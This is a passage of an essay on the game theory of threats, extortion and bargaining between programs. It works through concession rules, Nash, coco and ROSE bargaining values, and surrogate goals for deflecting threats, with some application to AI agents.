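|---|---|---|---|
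| Alice will press her button unless Bob pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shop will keep its goods unless Bob pays | No | No | No |
| A bank will repossess Bob's house unless he pays his mortgage | No, if the sale recovers the loan | No | Yes |
| A rival warns Bob of a profitable advertising campaign | No | No | Yes |
| The state will imprison Bob if he breaks the law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A boulder is rolling toward Bob's car | No | No | There is no other party |
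| Alice has set a boulder rolling toward Bob's car, and he can pay her for a way out | No, once it is rolling | Yes | Yes |

The cost test explains why a mortgage differs from extortion. If Bob stops paying, the bank repossesses the house to get its money back, and it would do so even if nothing could persuade him to pay. But one commenter on Nesov's essay imagines somebody who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 not to blow up yours. This is surely a threat, although carrying it out costs the threatener nothing. Alice could also make her own threat profitable to carry out by placing a $600 bet that Bob will lose his money, because pressing the button would then earn her $100.

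Comparing outcomes with a default is a standard way to define coercion. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), citing the philosopher Robert Nozick, describes coercion as limiting someone's choices by force or by threatening to make them worse off if they choose anything else. Choosing the default is difficult. If the default is that the other party does nothing, mortgages and competitors' advertising count as threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests using what the other party would do if just pursuing their own interests. This correctly excludes mortgages and advertising, but it makes the default depend on what the other party wants. Another of Nesov's commenters imagines someone demanding $1,000 to save a drowning child. The demand is an offer if it comes from a complete egoist, who would otherwise walk past, but extortion if it comes from anybody who would have helped for free. When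 firefighters strike, the union and the city can each accuse the other of endangering the public, because they disagree about what the firefighters owe.

The influence test is based on what the other player would do if they believed that incentives had no effect on Bob. The bank would still repossess the house and a natural boulder would still roll, but Alice would have no reason to threaten him. The test also identifies her as a threatener if she places a bet, or changes her preferences so that she enjoys harming people, because she would do either only to get money out of targets like Bob. The commenter who proposed this test saw that threateners would otherwise have an incentive to become sadistic, so that their threats could pass for offers.

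However, the influence test also classifies most criminal penalties as threats, since governments impose them largely to change people's behavior. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. Such a law technically extorts an egoist, but most people benefit from it and have reason to support it. Bob may therefore want an exception for penalties that leave people in general better off. Nesov's commenters also discuss nineteenth-century railways that put uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would buy second-class tickets. The benches were meant to influence passengers, but someone who refused on principle ever to travel second class would mostly hurt themselves.

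### Threats disguised as hazards

Bob can't apply the influence test just by running Alice's code. He could run her program against a target that always refuses. The selective program would leave that target alone, but the unconditional program would treat it like any other target, as a boulder would. The unconditional program is still a threat because Alice chose it hoping that some targets would pay. Bob can't see that reason in the code.

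If Bob always gets out of the way of boulders, Alice has a reason to make her threats look like boulders. She could also send a representative with no authority to negotiate, much as companies have customer service staff who can't grant refunds. Bob could respond by ignoring any hazard that somebody created to influence people. This removes Alice's incentive if he can discover where the hazard came from. Knowing who profits when he protects himself is only weak evidence of this, because an honest seller of crash barriers profits from natural boulders too.

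When Bob can't tell natural hazards from ones that people create, he has to compare how common they are. Suppose that each hazard has a 20% chance of destroying his $10,000, and that he can avoid it by paying $1,000 for protection. Let n be the number of natural hazards he meets, and k the number of extra ones that people would create if they knew that he always paid. Always paying costs him $1,000 × (n + k). If he always refuses, nobody creates hazards for him, so he loses $2,000 × n on average. Refusing is therefore cheaper only if k is larger than n. If most hazards are natural, Bob should pay for protection and accept that he will sometimes be paying Alice.

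Agents built on language models have to make these distinctions from ordinary descriptions of a situation. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival who will spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. A rival who expected the same advertisements to bring in customers would be competing normally, but might announce the plan in the same words. The researchers wanted their agents to respond in a particular way to one type of threat. In their most reliable methods, a model first decides whether a scenario contains that type of threat, and then a separate prompt produces the response. They also tested the agents on scenarios without threats, to check that their behavior there had not changed.

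### Refusing without reading

Bob could avoid the classification problem by submitting a program that always refuses and never reads Alice's code or messages. Her program could easily predict the refusal, because nothing she wrote could affect it.

A program that reads nothing can't trade. Suppose a builder offers to do a repair for $1,000 that is worth $1,500 to Bob. Ignoring the offer costs Bob $500, so missing two such offers cancels out the benefit of avoiding one $1,000 demand. The program also can't cooperate conditionally, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives a self-interested opponent no reason to cooperate.

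A program that reads before deciding whether to refuse can accept the repair and cooperate with a copy of itself. One of Nesov's commenters describes the aim as getting threateners to pick somebody else while traders still pick you. The program loses $500 when it mistakes the builder's offer for a threat and $1,000 when it mistakes Alice's threat for an offer. Open code makes the second mistake more likely, because Alice can read Bob's test for threats and look for a demand that passes it.

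Because Bob's program can read Alice's, Bob may also be tempted to allow exceptions for especially dangerous threats, which Alice can exploit. If his program pays whenever the expected punishment is more than five times the demand, Alice can raise her punishment probability to just over 0.5 and collect the $1,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might avoid this by ignoring any evidence that makes a threat more credible.

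Bob's program could also read what Alice is offering but ignore what she will do if he declines. It would accept a deal only if Bob would prefer it to staying exactly as he is. It would then buy the repair and refuse to pay Alice, without having to guess anyone's motives. But it would also stop paying the mortgage, ignore fines and drive into the boulder. Bob would have to add exceptions for contracts he has signed, laws he accepts and dangers that nobody created. Alice could then try to make her demand fit one of them, for instance by hiding it in a contract as a penalty clause.

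## Programs that concede with a chosen probability

The refusal program does badly against the unconditional threat program, because Bob loses more on average by refusing than he would by paying. He can recover some of the difference with a graded concession, a policy of paying occasionally but so rarely that Alice still loses by making the threat.

### The ultimatum game

The idea comes from bargaining. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter offers two people $10. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A selfish proposer who knows the responder will accept anything will offer $1. A responder who refuses everything below $5 will do better, but only if both players agree about what is fair. If the proposer believes the responder's fair share is $4.99 and offers that, both get nothing.

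Yudkowsky suggested in *Ultimatum Game* (2016) that the responder should accept unfair offers with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off on average than a fair offer would. Suppose they are splitting $10, the responder considers $5 fair, and the proposer offers $4. The proposer would keep $6, so if the responder accepts just under 5/6 of the time, the proposer gets just under $5 on average. If the offer is $1, the proposer would keep $9, so the responder should accept just under 5/9 of the time.

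The same reasoning works in other games. Let the gain be the amount by which a concession would lift the other side above its fair share, and let the loss be the amount by which a refusal would leave it below. If the target concedes with probability a, an unfair demand does not pay as long as

a × gain < (1 − a) × loss.

Solving for a gives the highest safe probability of conceding:

a < loss / (gain + loss).

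For the $4 offer, the gain is $1 and the loss is $5, which gives 5/6 again. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would be indifferent between offering $4 and $5. Yudkowsky therefore raises the fraction to the power 1.01, so the proposer's expected amount falls a little with each step away from $5.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
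| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A responder who always refused unfair offers would get nothing in the last four rows. A small disagreement also loses little money, since the responder would accept $4.99 about 99.8% of the time.

Yudkowsky later put the rule into a novel, *planecrash*, where children learn it by dividing sweets. In the passage that *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes, the teachers insist that refusing is not retaliation. An unfair offer may be an honest mistake, so the responder removes the proposer's profit from it and does no further damage.

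A refusal still looks wasteful when it happens, because the responder gives up $4 and gets nothing for it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests thinking of it as part of a reputation for following a known rule. A proposer can apply the same rule to a responder who demands too much. If a responder's code rejects everything below $9, Yudkowsky would offer the $9 at most 55% of the time. He makes an exception for demands that nobody designed, since nobody should turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

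Greedier versions of the rule can earn the responder less. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer, to push the proposer toward giving up nearly everything. The proposer's best reply would be to offer two-thirds of the money, which the responder would accept only 44% of the time. The responder would then average $2.96, compared with $5 under the original rule.

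### Chicken

In Chicken, the rule lets the target concede most of the time if a crash is bad enough. In this version Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Alice goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The players could toss a coin to decide who goes straight, which would give each of them 2 on average. Suppose Bob takes this as the fair outcome and Alice commits to going straight. If he swerves, she gets 5, a gain of 3. If he doesn't, she gets −100, a loss of 102. He can therefore swerve with any probability below 102/105, or about 97.1%, and she will still do worse on average than with the coin toss.

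If Bob swerves 97% of the time, Alice averages 1.85, so she would have done better to accept the coin toss. Bob averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving but far better than the −100 he would get by never swerving against a driver who can't turn back.

### The button case

In the button case, take the fair outcome to be that Alice makes no threat and Bob pays nothing. If he pays, Alice gains the demand d. If he refuses, she loses the cost of pressing the button, c, with probability p. His highest safe probability of paying is therefore

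a < p × c / (d + p × c).

Alice breaks even if a target pays with probability 500/1,500, or 33.3%, when punishment is certain, and 100/1,100, or 9.1%, when p = 0.2. These figures equal 100% minus the break-even share of refusers, because a single target who pays 9.1% of the time is worth as much to Alice as a population in which 9.1% of targets always pay and the rest always refuse.

The program could run as follows:

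```
GRADED CONCESSION PROGRAM
1. Read the demand d and the punishment probability p in Alice's code.
2. Estimate c, the cost to Alice of punishing.
3. Set a slightly below p × c / (d + p × c).
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
5. If the number is below a, pay. Otherwise refuse.
```

The table compares Bob's average losses when Alice threatens him whatever his program does. Paying every time would cost him $1,000 in each row.

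| Punishment probability | Highest chance of paying | Average loss if he always refuses | Average loss with graded concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | $2,000 | $1,909 |
| Just above 0.1 | 4.8% | About $1,000 | About $1,000 |

Bob has to refuse so often because punishing him costs Alice little. In Chicken, the threatener would lose 34 times what she stands to gain if they crashed. Pressing the button costs Alice half of what she stands to gain, so a one-in-five chance of pressing it costs her a tenth on average. For Bob to concede as often as the driver does, pressing the button would have to cost Alice $34,000, which is more than she has. The $10,000 that Bob would lose determines how much he benefits from conceding, but it isn't in the formula for how often he can concede without making the threat profitable.

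Randomizing the threat therefore helps Alice here too. Lowering p from 1 to 0.2 cuts Bob's saving from $3,000 to $91. Bob could pay a smaller demand more often. If Alice asked for $100 and always punished refusal, he could pay up to 83.3% of the time.

Bob can also pay more often if he can retaliate. His own button from *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the cost of each punishment to $2,500 for Alice and $11,000 for him. At p = 1 he could then pay up to 71.4% of the time, and his average loss would still fall from $7,000 to $3,857.

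### What the program has to know

Bob can read d and p in Alice's code, but the code may not include her costs. If he knows nothing about them, the safe choice is never to pay. If he knows only that pressing the button costs her between $100 and $500, he should assume $100. At p = 1, that lowers the limit on his probability of paying from 33.3% to 9.1%.

Alice has a reason to exaggerate what pressing the button costs her. If she convinces Bob that it costs $2,000, his program will pay up to 66.7% of the time at p = 1, and she will make an average of $500 per threat. If she has placed a bet that makes pressing the button profitable, she will profit even if his program never pays, so no probability of paying is low enough to deter her.

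Bob's random draw has to be as unpredictable as Alice's. Otherwise the selective threat program can predict when he will pay and make its demand only then. At p = 0.2, it would collect $1,000 from 9.1% of targets with predictable draws and never have to punish anyone. Bob's program should draw its number after the demand arrives, from a source that Alice can't predict.

Bob must then accept the result, although he would often rather draw again. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to do this without code. The author, who worked in risk analysis, told an employer the chance of staying after each possible performance rating: 100% for the highest rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% for a formal improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The employer did not see the roll, and had declined an offer to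 fix the random number in advance in a form that could be checked later. A program can let others inspect both the probability and the draw.

### Repeated offers

The formula assumes that a refusal ends the bargaining. If the proposer can make another offer, it loses nothing by trying an unfair one first. Suppose it offers a 9:1 split, which the responder accepts about half the time, and follows each refusal with a fair 5:5 split. The proposer then averages about $7 and the responder about $3. A proposer could also start with the worst possible offer and improve it slightly after each refusal, giving the responder many chances to accept a bad deal.

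Refusing all further unfair offers does not solve the problem, because in the first example the second offer is fair. The responder could instead reject the first offer outright, explain the rule and apply it only to an offer that the proposer cannot revise. It could also haggle until the proposer stops making concessions, then apply the rule to the last offer. Both methods require the responder to recognize a final offer. People also have honest reasons to return with a better offer. They may have found that their next-best option was worse than expected, or learned something about the value of the goods. A responder who refused to reopen negotiations would miss those deals, but it is hard to accept them without also rewarding people who held back a better offer on purpose.

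In the button case, repetition doesn't help Alice if each refusal carries its own risk of punishment, because every threat loses her money on average. Suppose instead that her program demands $1,000 five times and, only if Bob refuses all five demands, presses the button with probability 0.2. If Bob's program makes a new draw for each demand, with a 9.1% chance of paying each time, it has a 37.9% chance of paying at some point, and Alice makes $317 on average. Bob can prevent this by treating the five demands as a single threat and drawing only once.

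### Other people's concessions

Conceding with a chosen probability leaves very little margin for error. With p = 0.2, Alice loses $100 on average when she threatens a target who always refuses, but almost nothing when she threatens one who pays just under 9.1% of the time. If she can't tell targets apart, a few who always pay can make it profitable to threaten them all.

Yudkowsky describes this problem in the ultimatum game. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 out of $10 70% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts it 90% of the time, offering everyone $3 earns the proposer more than $5 on average. The other responders then have to refuse more often to make up for the doves.

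This may be why people refuse low offers more often than the rule requires. In experiments that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer who offered $3 could therefore expect $3.15, well below the $4.80 from offering $5. Subjects who scored highly on a test of careful reasoning accepted 92% of $4 offers, so a proposer facing them could expect $5.52 from offering $4, more than from making a fair offer.

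If 5% of targets always concede and Alice threatens everyone with p = 0.2, the remaining targets, including Bob, can concede at most 4.3% of the time before her threats become profitable. If 9.1% of targets always concede, her threats stay unprofitable only if the rest never do.

### Different ideas of fairness

The formula starts from a fair outcome, but the two sides may disagree about what is fair. (How to calculate a fair share is a separate problem.) Yudkowsky had considered such disagreements in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which constant cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. One player insists on defecting in one round while the other always cooperates, which would give them 14 and 9 respectively. Accepting would reward the first player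 for the demand, but refusing all compromise would leave both with 8.

Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. Each player lists the outcome they consider fair, followed by outcomes that are worse for both. The players then look for an outcome on both lists. If there is none, they both defect.

Suppose Alice thinks 100 each is fair, while Bob thinks he deserves 104 and she deserves 96. The first three entries in Alice's list are Yudkowsky's, and the other numbers are illustrative. Alice's payoff comes first.

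| Step | Alice's list | Bob's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100 | 96, 104 |
| 2 | 98, 99 | 95, 102 |
| 3 | 96, 98 | 94, 100 |
| 4 | 94, 97 | 93, 98 |
| 5 | 92, 96 | 92, 96 |

They meet at the fifth step, where Alice gets 92 and Bob 96. If Bob had agreed with Alice from the start, he would have got 100, so he gains nothing by exaggerating what he deserves.

Some waste seems unavoidable. Yudkowsky reports that Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can always reach an efficient outcome without giving players a reason to lie about their preferences. In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers fair for them. In the example, Alice would get 96 and Bob 100, which is better for both than 92 and 96. But Bob would get 100 whatever he claimed, so he would lose nothing by saying that Alice deserves only 50. Another commenter pointed out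 that a spiteful player would do this. With Yudkowsky's lists, Bob also lowers his own payoff when he pushes Alice's down.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized the idea as a procedure and analyzed what happens when both players are greedy. In its example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player. Each thinks they should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give them 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, they insist that the other get a tenth of a unit less than 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each of them about 0.77.

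Randomizing allows compromises that the game does not otherwise offer. In the four-round example, a player could accept the bargain of 14 and 9 with a probability just below two-thirds, and otherwise defect in every round. The player who demanded that bargain would then have an expected payoff of slightly less than 12. This follows the ultimatum rule, with a gain of 2 if the demand is accepted and a loss of 4 if it is refused.

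The descending list is of little use in the button case, because Alice can keep $10,000 by doing nothing and every entry below the first on Bob's list would leave her with less. Yudkowsky warns that the lists have to account for each side's other opportunities. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price does not leave them worse off if they can get the same offer next door and end up with the full number for less. The list works when both sides need an agreement to get something they want, but Alice's threat creates nothing to share. According to the 2013 post, its principle rules out giving in to blackmail. It does rule out paying every time, but a graded concession satisfies it on average, because Alice also ends up worse off than if she had made no threat.

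### Opting out

The list also requires both players to take part. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that a confident player may decline. In the example, an aligned AI called Friendly faces a misaligned AI called Clippy. Clippy is almost sure that Friendly will back down in a confrontation, and does not expect a fight to be very damaging. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly no longer has to fear a fight, so it can safely begin with a more ambitious demand. Clippy therefore expects to do better without the lists and opts out.

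DiGiovanni accepts that neither side gains by exaggerating once both have agreed to use the lists, but getting them to agree is difficult. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy refuses. That promise is hard to check because Clippy would need evidence of what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni extends the argument to programs. Suppose Bob's program starts with one demand and lowers it whenever it clashes with Alice's. Alice can then add a line to her program to demand more from any program that gives way. If Bob expects this, he may prefer a program that never adjusts its demand, and accept the risk of conflict.

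That line would gain Alice nothing against a correctly calculated graded concession, because a larger demand lowers the probability that Bob pays. If she always punishes refusal and raises her demand from $1,000 to $5,000, the limit on his probability of paying falls from 33.3% to 9.1%, and she still loses money on average. Bob also doesn't need her consent to use the rule. But a threatener as confident as Clippy may commit to the threat without considering Bob's policy, in which case Bob will pay occasionally and suffer the punishment much more often.

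## What counts as a fair outcome when one side can do harm

Bob's graded concession program took the fair payment in the button case to be zero. Any program that rejects unfair demands needs a fair point like this in its code. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a program that demands everything if it can prove the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than 50%. Half is a natural share of $10 from an experimenter, but in the button case it isn't clear what Alice and Bob should halve. If they share the money they save when she doesn't press the button, Bob owes her thousands of dollars, but if they start from what each of them already has, there is nothing to share.

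### Nash's model of bargaining with threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to situations where the players can threaten each other. When they can also pay each other, the model has two stages:

1. Each player commits to a threat, which is what they will do if there is no agreement. The result of carrying out both threats is called the threat point.
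2. The players choose the outcome with the largest total payoff, and divide the gain over the threat point equally.

Alice's best threat in the button case is to press the button. Bob has no way to harm her, so the threat point is a loss of $500 for Alice and $10,000 for Bob. Not pressing saves them $10,500 in total, and each is entitled to half, $5,250. Adding this to the threat point leaves Alice $4,750 ahead and Bob $4,750 behind, so Bob pays Alice $4,750 and she doesn't press the button.

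If pressing the button costs Alice c and Bob h, Bob pays Alice (h − c)/2. If Bob had $20,000 and the button destroyed all of it, he would pay $9,750. If pressing it instead cost Alice $5,000, he would pay $2,500. If Bob also had a button, which destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to him, the original payment would fall to $4,250.

Alice has no reason to leave the punishment to chance in this model, since with p = 0.2 she would receive only $950. Schelling's reasons for moderating a threat don't apply here, because they depend on threats sometimes failing and Nash's players always reach an agreement. The model also requires Alice to be bound by her threat, as she is if she submits a threat program. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly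 and can sign contracts.

An older method, due to Lloyd Shapley, starts from the amount each player can guarantee alone, which is $10,000 for Alice and nothing for Bob. It ignores the cost of carrying out a threat, so Bob pays $5,000 however much pressing would cost Alice. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, prefer the version based on Nash's model for this reason. They describe the result as the economic worth of a player's position, and use it to estimate the value in bribes of a public official's power to grant building permits. Such a figure may be a good estimate of what a powerful player can extract without being a fair price.

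### The coco value

A calculation that doesn't look like extortion can give the same answer. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) split any two-player game in which the players can pay each other into a team game and a competitive game. In the team game, both players receive the average of the two original payoffs. In the competitive game, each receives half the difference between their own original payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the highest payoff available in the team game plus the payoff that player can guarantee in the competitive game.

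Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total if the second vendor went to the airport, which would give them $600 and $80. The coco value is $440 and $240, so the first vendor pays the second $160 to move. Each ends up with $140 more than if both had gone to the beach.

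This is how the button case splits up, with Alice's amount first:

| | Team game | Competitive game |
|---|---|---|
| Alice does not press | $10,000, $10,000 | $0, $0 |
| Alice presses | $4,750, $4,750 | $4,750, −$4,750 |

Not pressing is best in the team game, and pressing is best for Alice in the competitive game. Adding the two results gives her $14,750 and Bob $5,250, so he again pays $4,750. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that this agreement is expected, because all the major solutions based on threats give the same result when players can make payments.

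The vendors would have carried out their fallback anyway, but Alice would carry out hers only to improve her bargaining position. A program that uses the coco value as its fair point would reward her for this. If Bob submitted such a program, it would pay her $1,000 demand, which is well below $4,750. It would also give anyone who could build a button for less than $4,750 a reason to build one.

### Changing the fallback

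In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor traces this problem to one of the five axioms from which Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value. Under this axiom, an extra option never makes a player worse off. Nash's axioms include a similar one, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes. Diffractor's counterexample is a driver in Chicken whose car was built without a steering wheel. Any sensible opponent will swerve. If the driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

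Diffractor first suggested replacing the threat point with an equilibrium, in which each player's fallback is their best response to the other's. Alice would then leave the button alone if talks failed, and Bob would owe her nothing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example, without payments, of how much the fallback matters. In equilibrium, both players get 3. One player has another option that lowers their own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 6. If they use it as a threat in Nash's model, the other player ends up with 2.5, which is worse than not bargaining.

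However, many games, including Chicken, have more than one equilibrium, and the players may disagree about which should be the fallback. A small change in preferences can also change the payment a lot. If pressing the button cost Alice $1, her fallback would be not to press, and Bob would pay nothing. If pressing earned her $1, her fallback would be to press, and he would pay $5,000.50.

A commenter also objected that agents who can choose their whole policy in advance may well choose to do harm if talks fail, to get a better bargain. Alice can do this in an open-source game, so Bob has to defend a fair payment of zero as he would a refusal program, by arguing that paying more would encourage threats. He can't defend it as a prediction of what will happen if he refuses.

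### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It averages over which player has the initiative, meaning which one gets to commit to a move first. The other player is assumed to respond by doing what is best for themselves. In an actual game, the players may race to commit first.

Suppose Alice has the initiative and makes some move. She can then pay Bob to do whatever makes their total as large as possible. She has to leave him only as much as he could have got by acting in his own interest, and can claim the rest. Let E(Alice) be the most she can claim in this way with any of her moves, let E(Bob) be the most he can claim when he has the initiative, and let T be the largest total available in the game. Alice's ROSE value is

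½ × T + ½ × (E(Alice) − E(Bob)),

and Bob's is the same with the names exchanged.

In the button case, T is $20,000. If Alice has the initiative and does not press, she must leave Bob his $10,000 and can claim the other $10,000. If she presses, the total falls to $9,500 and Bob has nothing, so she can claim only $9,500. E(Alice) is therefore $10,000. If Bob has the initiative, he must leave Alice the $10,000 she would have if she didn't press, so E(Bob) is also $10,000. Each player's ROSE value is $10,000, and Bob pays nothing.

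Pressing the button doesn't help Alice because it lowers both the total and the amount she must leave Bob by $10,000. She can claim the difference between the two, which stays the same if pressing is free and shrinks if pressing costs her money.

Diffractor designed the value around a list of desirable properties. The players reach the largest possible total payoff, and each gets at least what they could guarantee alone. Giving a player $100 before the game leaves them exactly $100 richer after it. Adding duplicates of existing options changes nothing, and small changes in payoffs have only small effects. Threat resistance protects Bob. It requires the result to stay the same if the players are given free buttons that destroy each other's payoffs.

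When only one player can act and the other can only pay, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution with a short list of such properties. The button case is of this kind, so the proof applies to it directly:

1. Suppose Alice can only leave the button alone. Both players can then be sure of $10,000, and that is what they get.
2. Let Alice also destroy any amount of her own or Bob's money for free. By threat resistance, the result is the same.
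3. Add the original button. Alice could already produce its effect by destroying $500 of her own money and $10,000 of Bob's, so it is a duplicate and changes nothing.
4. Take away the free destruction. Losing options can't help Alice, so she gets at most $10,000. She can guarantee $10,000 by not pressing, so she gets exactly that.

The last step uses the axiom that Diffractor blamed for the coco value, but only for the one player who has any moves.

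### Conditional threats and the baker

Threat resistance covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the other player does, but Alice's threat programs press the button only if Bob refuses. Suppose "press unless Bob pays $9,999" counts as one of Alice's moves. When she has the initiative, Bob will pay, because paying leaves him $1 and refusing leaves him nothing. The total is still $20,000, so she can claim $19,999. E(Bob) is still $10,000, but Alice's ROSE value rises to $14,999.50.

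The table shows what Bob pays Alice under each method. The bet is the one from the discussion of threats and prices.

| Version of the button case | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $4,750 | $0 |
| Bob has $20,000 and could lose all of it | $9,750 | $0 |
| Alice has a bet that turns pressing into a $100 profit | $5,050 | $100 |
| Her moves include "press unless Bob pays $1,000" | $4,750 | $500 |
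| Her moves include "press unless Bob pays $9,999" | $4,750 | $4,999.50 |

Diffractor acknowledges that a threatener still gains from conditional threats under the ROSE value, but in proportion to the demand rather than the harm. Alice's $1,000 demand would still earn her $500 if Bob stood to lose $1 million.

Excluding all conditional moves would also exclude ordinary trade. One reader imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Neither option earns the baker anything, so the baker's ROSE value is zero, and the customer would pay perhaps a cent to make the baker prefer handing it over. If the ingredients cost $1, the baker loses nearly $1. Agreeing on a price before baking would raise the price to about $1.01, which covers the ingredients but leaves almost no profit.

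The baker and Alice are in the same position mathematically. If the loaf is worth $4 to the customer, throwing it away leaves the customer $4 worse off at no cost to the baker, just as pressing a free button that destroyed $4 would. A method that ignores how much money people start with has to pay both of them or neither. Under the coco value, the baker and the owner of the $4 button each get $2. Under the ROSE value, both get nothing if they can only choose whether to cause the loss. If "hand over the loaf only for $3.99" also counts as a move, the baker gets about $2, but by the same reasoning Alice gets nearly half of Bob's money.

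Whoever writes Bob's program therefore has to decide which conditional moves to count. The formula doesn't include the information the program needs to pay the baker but not Alice, which is that customers have no claim to a loaf they haven't bought, whereas Bob already owns his $10,000.

### Unfinished parts of the theory

If the players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, because the method relies on an artificial exchange rate between their payoffs and more than one rate may work. When the players need each other's agreement to get anything, every ROSE solution is at least as good for both as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favorite acceptable outcome. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) studies bargaining in which a similar coin toss is the fallback.

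Alice's and Bob's programs could still clash if they aim for different solutions. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which one to choose, with each round leaving less to argue about, but hasn't proved that this works. Another reader asked what would stop a stubborn player from making threats in the later rounds.

Diffractor also has no fully satisfying proof that the ROSE value is the right choice when both players can act. It is not certain that every game without payments has a ROSE solution, because Diffractor's general existence proof relies on a condition that the ROSE value doesn't meet. Extending the theory to players with private information and deriving it from simpler assumptions about how agents behave are also open problems.

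In a later comment, Diffractor described a replacement that turned out to be vulnerable to conditional threats, and then a second one that provably avoids them but still needed a lot of work. Diffractor's posts since then are about other subjects, and nobody appears to have published work that builds on the ROSE value. Research on the coco value has continued, and *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the coco value to games with many players and many stages.

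## Programs that redirect threats to something harmless

Alice's button remains just as dangerous whether Bob refuses or concedes with a chosen probability. If she submits the unconditional threat program and Bob refuses, he still has a 20% chance of losing everything. A surrogate goal removes that danger by giving Alice something else to threaten. It is an extra goal that Bob builds into his program, such as preventing Alice from burning her own money, and he loses nothing if she thwarts it.

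### How a surrogate goal works

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) introduced the idea with an agent that wants to stay alive and may receive death threats. The agent adopts a second goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere. If the agent refuses the demand, the threatener makes a useless sphere instead of killing the agent.

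In the button case, pressing the button costs Alice $500, so a natural substitute is for her to burn $500 of her own money. Bob's program could run as follows:

```
SURROGATE GOAL PROGRAM
1. Read Alice's demand and her code.
2. If she threatens to burn $500 of her own money,
   treat this as a threat to press the button.
3. Decide whether to pay by Bob's original rule.
```

Alice can now replace "press the button" with "burn $500" in her own program. Her chance of getting the $1,000 and the cost of punishing a refusal stay the same. But Bob's expected loss from a refusal falls from $2,000 to nothing. The table shows the average results at p = 0.2 for different original rules.

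| Chance that Bob's program pays | Alice's result with either threat | Bob's loss if she threatens to press the button | Bob's loss if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$100 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 9.1% | About $0 | $1,909 | $91 |
| 50% | +$450 | $1,500 | $500 |
| 100% | +$1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The surrogate goal does not reduce payments, so a program that always pays gains nothing from it. Baumann presents it as a solution only to the risk that somebody carries out a terrible threat. Threateners can still extract money and become more powerful, but Bob can combine a surrogate goal with other defenses. The second row is the graded concession program with a surrogate goal added, which cuts Bob's average loss by about 95%.

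### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how the players' programs act that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original programs were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed the concept in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* for players who delegate a game to representatives. By default, each player tells their representative to play as well as possible. The players may be unable to predict the outcome, or may disagree about it, so they can't agree on a deal by comparing it with what they expect.

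Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play game G, and let u give the original players' payoffs. A game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, with certainty,

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every player. The representatives may have instructions to value the outcomes of G′ differently, but u always measures what the original players care about.

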